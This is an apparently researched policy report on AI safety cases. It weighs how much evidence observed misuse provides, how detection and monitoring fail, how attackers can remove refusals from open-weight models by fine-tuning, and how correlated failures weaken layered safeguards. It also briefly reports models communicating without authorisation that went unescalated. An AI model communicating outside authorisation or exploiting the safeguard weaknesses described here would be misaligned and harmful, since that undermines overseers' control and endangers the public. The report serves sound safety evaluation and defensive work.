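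- In the two cases involving venoms and toxins, the classifier let most of the work through by design, since it targets known weapons. Anthropic banned these accounts for breaking its rules on location, so the same work from a permitted country might have continued.

People with laboratories, relevant skills and in some cases probable access to dangerous viruses were therefore already using these models. A developer making a safety case can't assume that an absence of observed misuse in biology reflects a lack of capable users. The five cases also can't be used to estimate how common such use is, because Anthropic chose them as notable and says they are not typical. A wider search of 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

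Anthropic found no misuse of its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, apart from one attempt to copy a model's abilities. But the public version was available for less than three months of the period, and Anthropic withdrew it for part of that time. Mowshowitz adds that relatively few people had adopted it. The attackers may also have had little need for it, since they were doing well with weaker models that had fewer safeguards.

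The threat report stops in August. On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access. The centre said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen.

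*Double Trouble* (Nippon.com, 2026) reports that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. That is at least about eight times the spring rate. Many of the breaches probably involved AI, but the total includes some that didn't. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026).

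None of these figures measures how much any particular model contributed. A developer could truthfully say that nobody had linked its model to the Japanese breaches, but this would be very weak evidence that the model was not involved, because nobody had linked most of the breaches to any model.

### Delay and missed signals

A quiet period may only mean that an attack is still being prepared. The threat report describes a group in northern Yemen that used Claude in place of software engineers to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. They test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude why it had failed. Anthropic has no evidence that they fielded a working weapon. But they had already built simulation software that runs without Claude, so they could keep working after Anthropic banned them, and any later success would not appear in its logs.

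Others may see the harm but not connect it to a model. Anthropic points out that the deliberate release of a naturally circulating virus would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary outbreak. Even if investigators identified an attack, they would need the attacker's computer or the developer's logs to learn whether a model had helped.

Even when somebody sees a signal, they may not pass it on. In the letter to Anthropic, Casar also cites OpenAI's admission that one of its teams observed unauthorised communication by the company's models in late May, but that nobody escalated it as significant. A developer learns of an incident only if it logs the traffic, a monitor flags it, a person reads the alert and recognises what it means, and someone passes it on. If each of these five steps works 80 per cent of the time, the developer learns of only 33 per cent of incidents.

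Publication adds another delay. The August risk report covered events up to 15 July. Mowshowitz thinks this one-month gap would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems long.

### A record from different conditions

A model's users change as it becomes better known and easier to obtain. For example, a clean record among the vetted defenders who first had access to Claude Mythos Preview would have been little evidence of what the public would do with it. Littlewood and Strigini made the same point about ordinary programs, whose reliability can vary greatly from one group of users to another.

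New tools can change what people do with a model even when the model stays the same. In November 2025, Anthropic described a suspected state-sponsored group that had AI carry out attacks largely on its own. By September 2026, the company was seeing such attacks from every class of attacker it investigated, including individuals. Free software that automates much of the process helped these attackers. A year without such attacks by lone criminals would therefore have been weak evidence that the next year would be free of them.

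Changes to the safeguards raise a similar problem. Anthropic has repeatedly altered its classifiers to make them stronger and cheaper to run. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that running the repaired system for a long time seems to be the only way to gain confidence in it. A developer that updates its classifiers every month therefore has at most a month's record for each version, and can count earlier months only if it can argue that the updates left the relevant protection at least as strong.

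### Who decides what to publish

Most of the evidence about misuse comes from the companies whose models people misuse. Anthropic voluntarily published its contractor gap and its biological cases, so the absence of other reports from it is somewhat more informative than the absence of reports from a company that publishes nothing. The number of incidents a developer reports is still a bad measure of how dangerous its models are, because a company with no investigators would report the fewest.

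Outside review helps less if the company controls publication. While METR was piloting its reviews, Anthropic could veto their release. METR reports that Anthropic made no redactions in the review of automated research. METR was also free throughout to say that a review was under way, so outsiders would have noticed if it was never published. METR wants future agreements to let the company redact reviews but not block them.

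Anthropic also had a copy of Mythos 5 check a section of its August risk report against internal messages and documents. According to The Next Web, the model wrote that the section was largely faithful but that part of it was "more reassuring than the full record supports". The review also criticized Anthropic for entirely redacting one of the most informative incidents about how its models behave, when it could have published an abstract version. Anthropic printed the criticisms and called them fair. Because an Anthropic model has a conflict of interest when reviewing Anthropic's report, its criticisms carry more weight than its praise.

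Readers can infer more from a developer's silence about misuse if the developer has promised in advance to disclose certain incidents within a fixed time, and an outsider with access to the logs confirms that it has done so. The developer should also publish how much traffic it searched, what method it used and how many cases it found, so that readers can tell whether it found no misuse or did not look for any.

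### When a good record deserves weight

The best argument for counting the absence of observed misuse as evidence of safety is that deployment tests things no evaluator can. Millions of people use a model in ways its developer never imagined, with tools that didn't exist when testing began. If the model made serious attacks easy for anyone who asked, the evidence would soon be hard to miss. Even if only 30 per cent of attacks are detected, a year with none observed rules out a rate above 10 a year at 95 per cent confidence. This is far from proof of safety, but it does exclude the most alarming forecasts, and a reviewer who took those forecasts seriously before release should give them less weight a year later.

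For rare catastrophes, a developer can learn more by counting the steps that come before them. In the invented power-grid example, 50 people a year used the model to plan an attack, but even without safeguards the model added only 1.5 successful attacks a year. A monitor that caught 30 per cent of these projects would find about 15 a year. If it found none in a year, the developer could conclude with 95 per cent confidence that there were no more than 10 such projects a year, a fifth of the original estimate. The estimated harm would also fall to a fifth, even though the developer had learned nothing new about the model's capabilities.

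The 30 per cent detection rate has to come from a measurement. The developer could have 40 test teams imitate attackers over several weeks, without telling the monitoring staff. If the staff caught 12 teams, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 17 and 47 per cent. At 17 per cent, there could have been up to 18 real projects in a year when none was detected. The teams also have to resemble the attackers in the threat model, since a monitor that catches careless novices may miss a patient expert.

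Before release, the developer should write down how many misuse attempts it expects to detect if its safety case is right, and how many if it is wrong. If it expected to detect 15 attempts and detected none, it may face fewer attackers than it thought, or its monitoring may have failed, as it did on the contractor platforms. The developer should confirm that the monitors were running before it lowers its estimate of the risk.

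## Justifying the release of open weights

A developer can monitor only the copies of a model that it runs itself. Once it publishes the weights, anyone can run the model on their own machines, and nearly every safety argument that replaced the claim that the model lacks the dangerous capability no longer holds.

The classifiers that block dangerous exchanges are separate programs on the developer's servers, so a person who downloads the model can leave them out. Refusals are part of the model, but anyone who has the weights can train it further, which often removes them easily. Some open models rarely refuse to begin with. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the hacking or dual-use biology tasks set by the safety nonprofit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. The developer also can't vet users,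 ban them or see what they do. It learns of misuse only if someone else discovers it and identifies the model, so a lack of known incidents is weak evidence that the model isn't being misused.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) stresses in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a developer loses these options permanently, because people can copy and redistribute a published model. In the invented power-grid example, removing the safeguards raised expected deaths from 12 to 600 a year, and a developer that has published the weights can't lower that number by fixing the model.

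Publishing the weights lets anyone test the exact model without the company's permission. But unless testers get access before the release, their results come too late to affect the decision to publish.

### Testing the worst case

OpenAI faced this problem in August 2025, when it published the weights of gpt-oss. Makers of other open models had estimated the possible harm by measuring how often the released version refused unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) instead measured how dangerous a hostile user could make the model. They assumed the attacker had technical expertise and a computing budget of a million dollars or more, but couldn't build such a model from scratch. Acting as that attacker, they trained gpt-oss to stop refusing, and then to be as good as possible at biology or hacking.

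They compared the results with those of three open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and of o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged below its "High" level in both fields.

In biology, the extra training helped a lot, partly because the model no longer refused. The retrained model beat o3 by one point on a test of unwritten laboratory knowledge but did worse than o3 on OpenAI's other biology tests. It was still worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. On four outside tests run with the nonprofit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model. In hacking, the extra training barely helped. Every version of gpt-oss matched or trailed o3, and no model completed any of the five simulated networks without hints.

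METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang gave feedback on the work. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed it and concluded that even the retrained model did not reach High in either field (OpenAI, *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, 2025).

This is another inability argument. The most dangerous version of gpt-oss that OpenAI could make was at most roughly as capable as o3, and o3 was below the High threshold, so gpt-oss was too. This is the right form of argument for an open model, and far more convincing than a refusal rate, because it doesn't depend on refusals that an attacker can remove.

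However, the margin in biology was small. OpenAI had described the models that preceded ChatGPT agent as "on the cusp" of High, and the retrained gpt-oss roughly matched one of them, o3, on the outside tests.

The claim also has to remain true for as long as anyone keeps a copy of the model. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small and their supporting software basic, so later attackers may achieve more with the model. They estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75 per cent of professional-level hacking exercises. They thought this many attempts might deter someone who has to stay unnoticed on a live network, but not someone searching published code in private. Attempts are also now inexpensive. AISI estimates that a long run on one of its simulated networks cost $1.19 with the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro, and at that price 367 runs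 would cost about $440.

If a closed model fails a test like this, its developer can rely on safeguards instead. The developer of an open model has to withhold the weights, release a weaker model or find a different kind of argument for safety. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might reach High capability if progress continued at the same pace, and that developers would then need new methods to keep releasing them safely.

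In hacking, that point arrived quickly. In July 2026, UK AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, an open model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders and was built with a way through. If that success rate is accurate and attempts are independent, an attacker would have better than even odds of succeeding at least once in seven attempts. The testers concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own, given initial access.

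K3 was still well behind the best closed models. On average it reached step 17, while the most capable US models reached step 28.5. It did not take full control of the target in any of 41 exploit-writing tasks, while the leading models did in about 20. An inability argument might still hold for K3 for attacks on hardened targets, but not for attacks on small companies with poor security. Nobody had to retrain K3 to get these results, because its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

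### Leaving the knowledge out

A developer could instead try to publish a model that never learned the dangerous material. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens (word fragments).

The filter had two stages. The first flagged documents that contained at least two suspicious terms from a list of keywords, and a small classifier then checked whether the flagged documents were about dangerous biology. More than 90 per cent of documents were not flagged and did not need the second stage, so filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing used for training. A stricter version omitted the classifier and removed every flagged document, about 8 per cent of the documents in the main training stage.

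The filtered models did poorly on questions used as a proxy for knowledge about biological threats, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The models also resisted attempts to teach them the missing material through up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text. Attackers can usually undo safeguards added after training within several hundred steps.

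That is a large improvement, but the longest attack still used little computing. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, it took about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, or roughly nine hours on one Nvidia H100 chip at 40 per cent of its peak speed. The attacker imagined in the gpt-oss study could use thousands of times as much. Such an attacker would also need suitable text, which may be harder to get than computing time, but the experiment doesn't show that filtering would stop them.

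The models were also small. Mistral Large 4, an open model released in October 2026, has about 145 times as many parameters. The researchers trained their unfiltered model only until it correctly answered half of a public set of four-choice questions, where guessing would get a quarter right. Their experiment therefore can't show whether a much stronger model could work out the missing facts from ordinary biology.

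The clearest limit of filtering is that a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone supplies, for example through a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues found that another kind of safeguard helped with this problem, but none of the defences they tested stopped an attacker who combined approaches. Filtering therefore works best for knowledge that is hard to find, and adds little protection if a novice can look up the missing facts and give them to the model.

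How thoroughly developers remove the data also seems to matter. For gpt-oss, OpenAI filtered out hazardous material and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared it with o4-mini, a similar model trained without the halving, and found no substantial difference in biology. This is consistent with the *Deep Ignorance* result, because a model can still learn a fact when half the copies remain, but not when all of them are removed.

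Filtering is likely to be harder for hacking, which draws heavily on ordinary programming. When gpt-oss failed hacking tasks, it was usually because of a general weakness, such as using time poorly or giving up too soon. A developer that wants its model to be good at programming will try to fix those weaknesses, which may also make the model better at hacking.

### When similar models are already available

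Developers of open models often argue from marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what other models and tools already pose. In 2024, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues gave this argument a standard form with a six-step framework in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They found that the research then available was too limited to establish the marginal risk of open models.

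Recent evidence makes the framework easier to apply. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reported on 29 October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the cost at roughly $1,000 for each of six Firefox releases. The six steps would look like this:

1. Identify the threat. An attacker reads a published fix, works out the flaw and attacks users who don't have the update yet.
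2. Estimate the existing risk. Skilled people can already do this by hand, and a closed model might help them.
3. List the existing defences. Browsers usually update automatically, so the attacker has little time.
4. Look for evidence of added risk. An open model can now do the work for about $1,000.
5. Ask how easily people can defend against it. A large browser maker could ship its fixes faster, but a small software project might struggle.
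6. State the uncertainties. Nobody knows how many attackers lacked the skill but would pay $1,000.

The fourth step depends on what else is available, and thus on how far open models trail closed ones. Several groups have measured this.

| Measurement | Open model | Months behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, hacking, models released January–September 2025 | Several | 6 to 10 |
| AISI, short hacking tasks, 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
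| AISI, short hacking tasks, 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 |
| AISI, simulated network, 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 |
| Epoch AI, hacking, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, general ability, since January 2026 | Average of the best | 4 |

The general figure comes from Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks. The methods differ too much to tell whether the gap in hacking widened between AISI's tests and October. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* suggests the gap may be shrinking on some long tasks. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model scored zero on one of Irregular's test suites. Closed models began to solve some of its tasks in early 2026, and K3 has since begun to do so too.

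Public benchmarks can also make open models look closer to the frontier than they are. In December, Amazon (2026) compared its new open model, Ergo, with rivals. Moonshot's newer model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, beat the closed Claude Opus 5.5 by 77.9 per cent to 71.3 on a public coding test. Opus 5.5 won by 85.3 per cent to 58.6 on private tasks from Amazon's own businesses. A developer that uses public scores to argue that its model adds nothing should repeat the comparison on tasks that no developer could have trained for.

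Open models trail closed ones by six to seven months, which undermines the claim that a new open model adds nothing because closed models can already do as much. An attacker using a closed model has to get past its filters and avoid being banned, and leaves a record in the provider's logs. An open model offers the same help without those obstacles, so the comparison with closed models is fair only to the extent that their safeguards fail.

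Comparing the model with other open models gives a better argument, which may be entirely sound if the model is less capable than the best of them. But developers cannot use this argument for models that are more capable than every other open model, and these are the models whose release gives attackers new abilities.

Small increases in risk also add up. If every developer accepts a release that raises an attacker's chance of success by 5 per cent over the best open model so far, each can call its marginal risk small, but fifteen such releases would double the chance. Wallace and colleagues warned about this in 2025 and urged developers to consider absolute risk too.

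Releasing the weights of a leading model would do less harm if a rival were about to publish an equally good model, but it would still do some. If an unprotected model adds 1.5 successful attacks a year, as in the power-grid example, and a rival would have published an equally good one three months later, the early release adds about 0.4 attacks. A developer that uses this argument to justify a release needs evidence about its rivals' plans.

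The gap also gives a rough forecast. Some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI has measured came in April 2026, with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. At a gap of six to seven months, open models would match those models in October or November 2026, and GPT-6 Astra, the first model OpenAI rated Critical in cybersecurity, in March or April 2027. AISI cautions that its measured gap doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the April jumps.

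In *How far behind are open models*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a contributor suggests that open models probably pass absolute thresholds of usefulness, however far ahead the frontier is. The contributor's example is programming, but the same is true of attackers, who need only a model good enough for their target.

### Three releases in late 2026

In October, Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro and said it had reduced the model's offensive hacking abilities (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*, 2026). Constantin reports that it did this partly by cutting hacking data (*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, 2026). Maier calls the company's account of how it measured and reduced the ability to write working exploits frank and unusual for a launch, but notes that it appeared in a launch post and not a technical report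 (*Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026).

This may not protect anyone much. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as K3 with much more training added. Cutting data from the added training doesn't remove what K3 had already learned, so the resistance O'Brien and colleagues measured in models that never saw the filtered text may not carry over. The added training also made the model better at long tasks with many steps, and weakness at such tasks had limited gpt-oss's hacking ability. Anyone who wants K3's hacking ability can also still download K3.

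Moonshot could still make the modest claim that K3.1 Pro is no better at writing exploits than K3. This claim would be useful, and outsiders could test it. A reviewer should ask for both models' scores after retraining them as an attacker would, because comparing the released versions would mostly show how they behave for users who don't modify them.

Mistral advertised the cyber skills of its model, Mistral Large 4. It opened the model to the public through its own servers on 6 October and promised its customers the weights by the end of the month. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, before publishing the weights, Mistral spent three weeks on extra training that raised the model's scores in coding and cyber defence. In its release post, Mistral says that the weights advance "the frontier of open models in agentic coding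 and cybersecurity" and that the model leads open-weight benchmarks in defensive security.

Defenders need such a model, but finding a flaw takes much the same skill whether the goal is to fix it or exploit it. A high defensive score is therefore also a reason to test the model's offensive ability. The advertising also conflicts with the marginal argument, because a model that advances the frontier of open models adds something to what attackers can already download. In Amazon's later tests, Mistral Large 4 scored well behind K3.1 Pro in coding, so its marginal risk may be smaller than the advertising implies, though those tests did not measure hacking.

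Amazon released Ergo on 1 December. The model has 1.1 trillion parameters, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026). The launch post compares it with other models on twelve benchmarks of coding, science and office work. None tests for help with weapons or hacking, so the scores can't support a claim that Ergo lacks those abilities. The benchmark closest to a safety test measures machine-learning research. Ergo scored 24.5 on it, below Kimi K3.1 Pro at 29.6 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 57.5, which suggests that Ergo would add little to the risk from automated AI research.

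Amazon already has a suitable format for a safety justification. Its *Frontier Model Safety Framework* sets out how the company identifies and manages severe risks, and Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026) used it to evaluate an earlier model, Nova 2.0 Lite. Their evaluation covered weapons, offensive hacking and automated AI research. A reviewer should expect at least as much for Ergo, plus results after hostile retraining, because Amazon can't recall Ergo if the evaluation is wrong.

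### Release now or release later

AISI lists several benefits of open weights: organisations can run the model without sending data to its maker, adapt it to their own work, pay only for computing and rely on a version that no provider can change or discontinue. Some safety research, including part of AISI's own, requires access to the weights. Nolan (2026), in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*, reports that Mistral is courting businesses worried about losing access to closed AI. They had some reason to worry, since customers lost access to Claude Fable 5 in June when Anthropic withdrew it after a government order.

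In July, the security researcher Joshua Saxe made a broader case for release in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (Saxe, 2026). He argues that defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power and control the software under attack, so they can check it before it ships. He adds that skilled teams could already break into almost any organisation, so they gain less from AI than defenders do, and that years of widely available AI help with deception have not transformed crime. He also thinks it very risky for American companies to abandon the market for open models.

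Most of this supports giving defenders powerful models, which a developer can also do without releasing the weights. Saxe wants strong hacking abilities to be widely available in closed models, with monitoring and a rapid response to abuse. Saxe also notes that attackers can make open models more useful to themselves than closed ones. To justify open weights in particular, a developer has to point to benefits that closed access can't provide, such as privacy, independence or lower cost. It should also measure those benefits against the same baseline as the risk. If a similar open model already exists, releasing another adds little risk but also little benefit for defenders.

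By October, the argument from past calm looked weaker. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures that people had begun to call "Black October". The emergency responders were strained, which Lambert took as a sign that the system was working. The disclosures don't show whether attackers or defenders are ahead, because defenders may be finding the flaws first. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre thought good practice would have stopped nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it saw that autumn, which supports Saxe's view.

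The case for delaying release depends on what defenders can do in the meantime. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as a window in which defenders can use the best closed systems to prepare. Suppose, for illustration, that they fix half of the remaining flaws every three months. About 10 per cent of the flaws would be left after ten months and about 40 per cent after four, so shortening the window from ten months to four would leave attackers with four times as many flaws to exploit.

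A delay also keeps most of the benefits of openness, since users get the same model a few months later. It costs the developer sales and may achieve little if a rival releases a similar model first, so it works best when the leading open developers all wait. A delay helps more against hacking than against biological weapons, because society can't fix its biological vulnerabilities with a software update. If a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, waiting a few months would change little, and the developer would have to release a model that lacks the relevant knowledge or keep the weights closed.

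Developers already leave a short interval between offering a model on their own servers and publishing its weights. The interval was about three weeks for Mistral and eleven days for Kimi K3. AISI and CAISI published their assessment of Kimi K3 four days before the weights were due, and had managed to run only a selective set of hacking tests by then. A developer could use this interval much better by setting no fixed date for the weights, giving outside testers a version that doesn't refuse requests, and stating in advance which results would stop publication.

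## Borrowing from industries that assume the hazard is present

Operators of oil platforms, nuclear reactors, chemical plants and laboratories that study deadly viruses argue that they control the danger, because they have never been able to argue that it is absent. A regulator can stop them if it disagrees. A developer whose model can do serious harm has to make the same kind of argument, so it may be able to borrow these industries' methods.

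### Four regimes

On 6 July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, and killed 167 people. The Scottish judge William Cullen led the public inquiry. Offshore Technology's *Piper Alpha Disaster* recounts that he traced the first leak to simultaneous maintenance work on a pump and its safety equipment.

Until then, inspectors had enforced one rigid set of rules on every installation in British waters, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Safety Management Changing in U.K. North Sea* (1991). Cullen's reforms made each operator identify the hazards on its own platform and show how it would control them. The central requirement, according to Baily's *Offshore Northern Europe U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges* (1996), is that the operator submits a safety case for each installation and the regulator accepts it before operations begin. The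 rules took effect in 1993 under the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). Operators spent an estimated £1 billion upgrading their platforms and management systems.

Nuclear plants rely on defence in depth, a series of barriers in which each backs up the one before. Designers try to prevent faults, then add systems to shut down and cool the reactor, a containment building around it, and emergency plans for the surrounding area. Since 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has also aimed to keep the risk that a reactor accident promptly kills someone living nearby below 0.1 per cent of that person's risk from all other accidents. Its working benchmark is that a reactor's core should be damaged less than once in 10,000 years of operation. A hundred reactors that only just met this benchmark would have about one damaged core a century between them. Operators estimate the frequency of core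 damage by combining the failure rates of pumps, valves and people across a large number of possible accidents.

The operator of a high-containment laboratory claims that a pathogen cannot get out unless several barriers fail. At the highest containment level, staff wear air-supplied suits or handle pathogens inside sealed cabinets, filters clean the outgoing air, and all waste is decontaminated. In July 2019, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention halted work on dangerous pathogens at the Army's Fort Detrick laboratory, partly because of problems with decontaminating wastewater, and did not have to show that anything had escaped.

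Chemical plants and fuel depots make the most explicit calculation, estimating how often each kind of accident would get past all of their protections.

| Industry | Claim | Main evidence | Who checks | What stops operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offshore oil | The operator has found the major hazards and controls them | A safety case for each installation | HSE, in Britain | The regulator does not accept the safety case |
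| Nuclear power | Several barriers protect the public, and severe accidents are rarer than a target | Risk calculations, equipment tests, inspections | The NRC, in the US | A shutdown order |
| Chemical plants and fuel depots | Each serious accident is rarer than a tolerable frequency | Analysis of each protective layer, test records | HSE and the environmental regulators, in Britain | A ban on operating with seriously deficient protections |
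| High-containment laboratories | A pathogen cannot escape unless several barriers fail | Tests of filters, air pressure and decontamination | The CDC and the Department of Agriculture, in the US | Suspension of the laboratory's registration |

### When protective layers fail together

Fuel depots use layer of protection analysis. An analyst takes one accident, such as a petrol tank overflowing and exploding, and estimates how often something happens that could cause it. They multiply that frequency by the chance that each protective layer fails when needed, then compare the result with a tolerable frequency.

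*Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, British guidance written after the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot, gives frequencies for judging whether the risk of a fatal accident is acceptable. An accident that would kill one person is broadly acceptable if it happens less than once in 100,000 years. If it happens more often than that but less than once in 10,000 years, it is tolerable only if the operator has reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. An accident that would kill 11 to 50 people is broadly acceptable only if it happens less than once in 10 million years.

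Suppose a dangerous event starts once in ten years, and each of two protective layers fails once in 100 demands. If the layers are independent, the frequency of the accident is:

0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001 a year, or once in 100,000 years

Now suppose that 10 per cent of each layer's failures have a cause that disables both, such as a power cut or a mistake by the technician who services them. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, explain the usual way to calculate the effect, a model that dates from 1975. If p is the chance that a layer fails and β is the share of its failures with a common cause, then:

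chance that both fail = ((1 − β) × p)² + β × p

With p at 0.01 and β at 0.1, this is 0.000081 + 0.001, or about 11 in 10,000 demands, compared with 1 in 10,000 if the layers were independent. The accident now happens about once in 9,300 years, which is slightly too often to be tolerable under the guidance, even if it would kill only one person.

| Version of the example | Total failures of protection in 10,000 demands | Years between accidents |
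|---|---|---|
| Two independent layers | 1.0 | 100,000 |
| 1% of failures shared | 2.0 | 50,000 |
| 5% shared | 5.9 | 17,000 |
| 10% shared | 10.8 | 9,300 |
| 10% shared, with a third layer | 10.0 | 10,000 |
| 10% shared, with two layers that are each ten times as reliable | 1.0 | 99,000 |

Adding a third layer barely helps, because in this model a shared cause disables every layer. This is pessimistic when the layers are very different, but it shows why counting layers is a poor way to judge safety. The value of β is mostly a judgement. Rausand and Lundteigen describe a checklist in the safety standard IEC 61508 that gives between 1 and 10 per cent for sensors and valves. An older checklist gives values up to 30 per cent. Layers are more likely to fail together if they share a design, software, maintenance staff or location.

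Companies often get these analyses wrong. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) covers 15 that fuel depots had submitted to HSE. Many failed to show that their layers were independent. Often two layers seemed to depend on the same level sensor or controller, or the person who ran the filling operation also had to respond to the alarm. The claimed chance that all of a depot's layers would fail ranged from one in 1,000 to about one in five. None of the 15 explained how the analysts had looked for events that could start an overflow, and only one tested how much its result depended on an uncertain input.

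One depot counted a faulty tank gauge as a cause of overfilling, then claimed protection from an alarm that relied on the same gauge. It also claimed that staff training cut the risk by a factor of five and that its fire alarm and emergency procedures halved it. Chambers and colleagues considered both claims inappropriate in this kind of analysis. Without them, the calculated accident frequency would be ten times as high.

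Even so, 11 of the 15 analyses recommended a more reliable system to prevent overfilling, and the reviewers thought this recommendation was the right response to such uncertain numbers. In later slides for HSE's laboratory, Chambers (2016) warned that the method works poorly for complex systems because too many of their failures depend on one another.

### What transfers to AI

The rules for deciding what counts as a layer transfer well to AI. The fuel guidance requires each layer to be effective, independent of the other layers and of whatever started the event, and auditable, which may require realistic tests. An effective layer detects the danger, determines what to do and acts in time, so a gas detector that only sounds an alarm is part of a layer. By this standard, an AI classifier that blocks a request is a complete layer. A monitor that flags conversations afterwards is complete only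 if someone reads the flag and acts before the attacker has what they need.

Developers can measure whether two layers of defence fail independently instead of assuming that they do. Suppose testers try the same 10,000 attacks on a model's classifier and, separately, on its refusal training, and each layer lets 100 through. If the layers failed independently, about one attack would get past both. If 11 do, the formula above implies that about 10 per cent of each layer's failures are shared. A developer that had multiplied the two failure rates would have underestimated the risk by a factor of 11.

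There are reasons to expect some overlap. A developer may train both layers on the same examples of dangerous requests, and the same staff may configure both layers. On Anthropic's contractor platforms, a single setting switched off both blocking and logging.

AI developers can also borrow the practice of regular proof tests. A broken safeguard can look like a working one that has had nothing to block, so engineers test protective equipment on a schedule. If a safeguard breaks r times a year and engineers test it every t years, it is out of action about r × t / 2 of the time. For a channel whose classifier fails once a year, monthly tests would leave it unprotected about 4 per cent of the time, and daily tests about 0.14 per cent.

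The fuel guidance also limits how much credit an analyst can take for a safeguard. A control or alarm system that doesn't meet the relevant engineering standard can reduce the calculated risk by a factor of ten at most. The guidance similarly limits how low a failure rate the analyst can claim for such a control system, even if its past record looks better. A reviewer could treat AI safeguards the same way until someone independent has tested them. In the invented power-grid example, the developer could let at most one in 1,500 attackers through. With a tenfold limit on each layer, it would need four independent layers to claim it met that target, or good evidence that one of them deserves more credit.

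An outside regulator could also, in principle, judge an AI developer's safeguards. An oil company cannot accept its own safety case, but OpenAI's own leadership decided that the safeguards for GPT-6 Astra were sufficient. A regulator could follow the rule the CDC applied at Fort Detrick and suspend access to a model when an important safeguard stops working, even if no one has found misuse.

AI developers cannot rely on stable failure rates the way these industries do. A rate of one failure in 100 demands is useful for a valve because future demands will resemble past ones and the same design may stay in service for decades. But attackers choose what demands to place on a model's safeguards. If one attack in 100 succeeds, they can search for it and reuse it, so the safeguards may fail almost every time until the developer fixes the weakness. Developers also change their models and safeguards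 within months, sometimes before they have enough data to estimate a rate. They can still state failure rates, but each rate applies only to a particular version and set of attack methods.

The first number in the calculation is also a problem for AI models. Fuel depot operators know how often they fill their tanks, but nobody can count the people who would use a model to attack a power grid.

### Defining the attacker in advance

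Nuclear plant operators must also defend against people who look for weaknesses. Regulators set a design basis threat, which describes the attackers that a plant must be able to defeat. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has had one in its regulations since 1979 and revises it when the threat changes.

The public version, in *§ 73.1 Purpose and scope* of the online code of US federal regulations (eCFR), describes well-trained attackers who are willing to kill or be killed. They may attack in several groups through different entrances, with automatic weapons, explosives and help from an insider. The plant must also withstand vehicle bombs on land and water, and cyberattacks. US rules leave defence against attacks by enemy states to the government.

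A fixed description of the attackers keeps the argument over a nuclear plant's security from going on indefinitely, because critics can't reject the plan by imagining a stronger force and the operator can't quietly plan for a weaker one. AI developers mostly decide for themselves which attackers to plan for. A regulator could instead require safeguards to withstand, for example, a team of five people with recent doctorates, $1 million, six months and an accomplice at one of the developer's customers. The description should include the AI tools the attackers have, and it would need updating far more often than the nuclear one.

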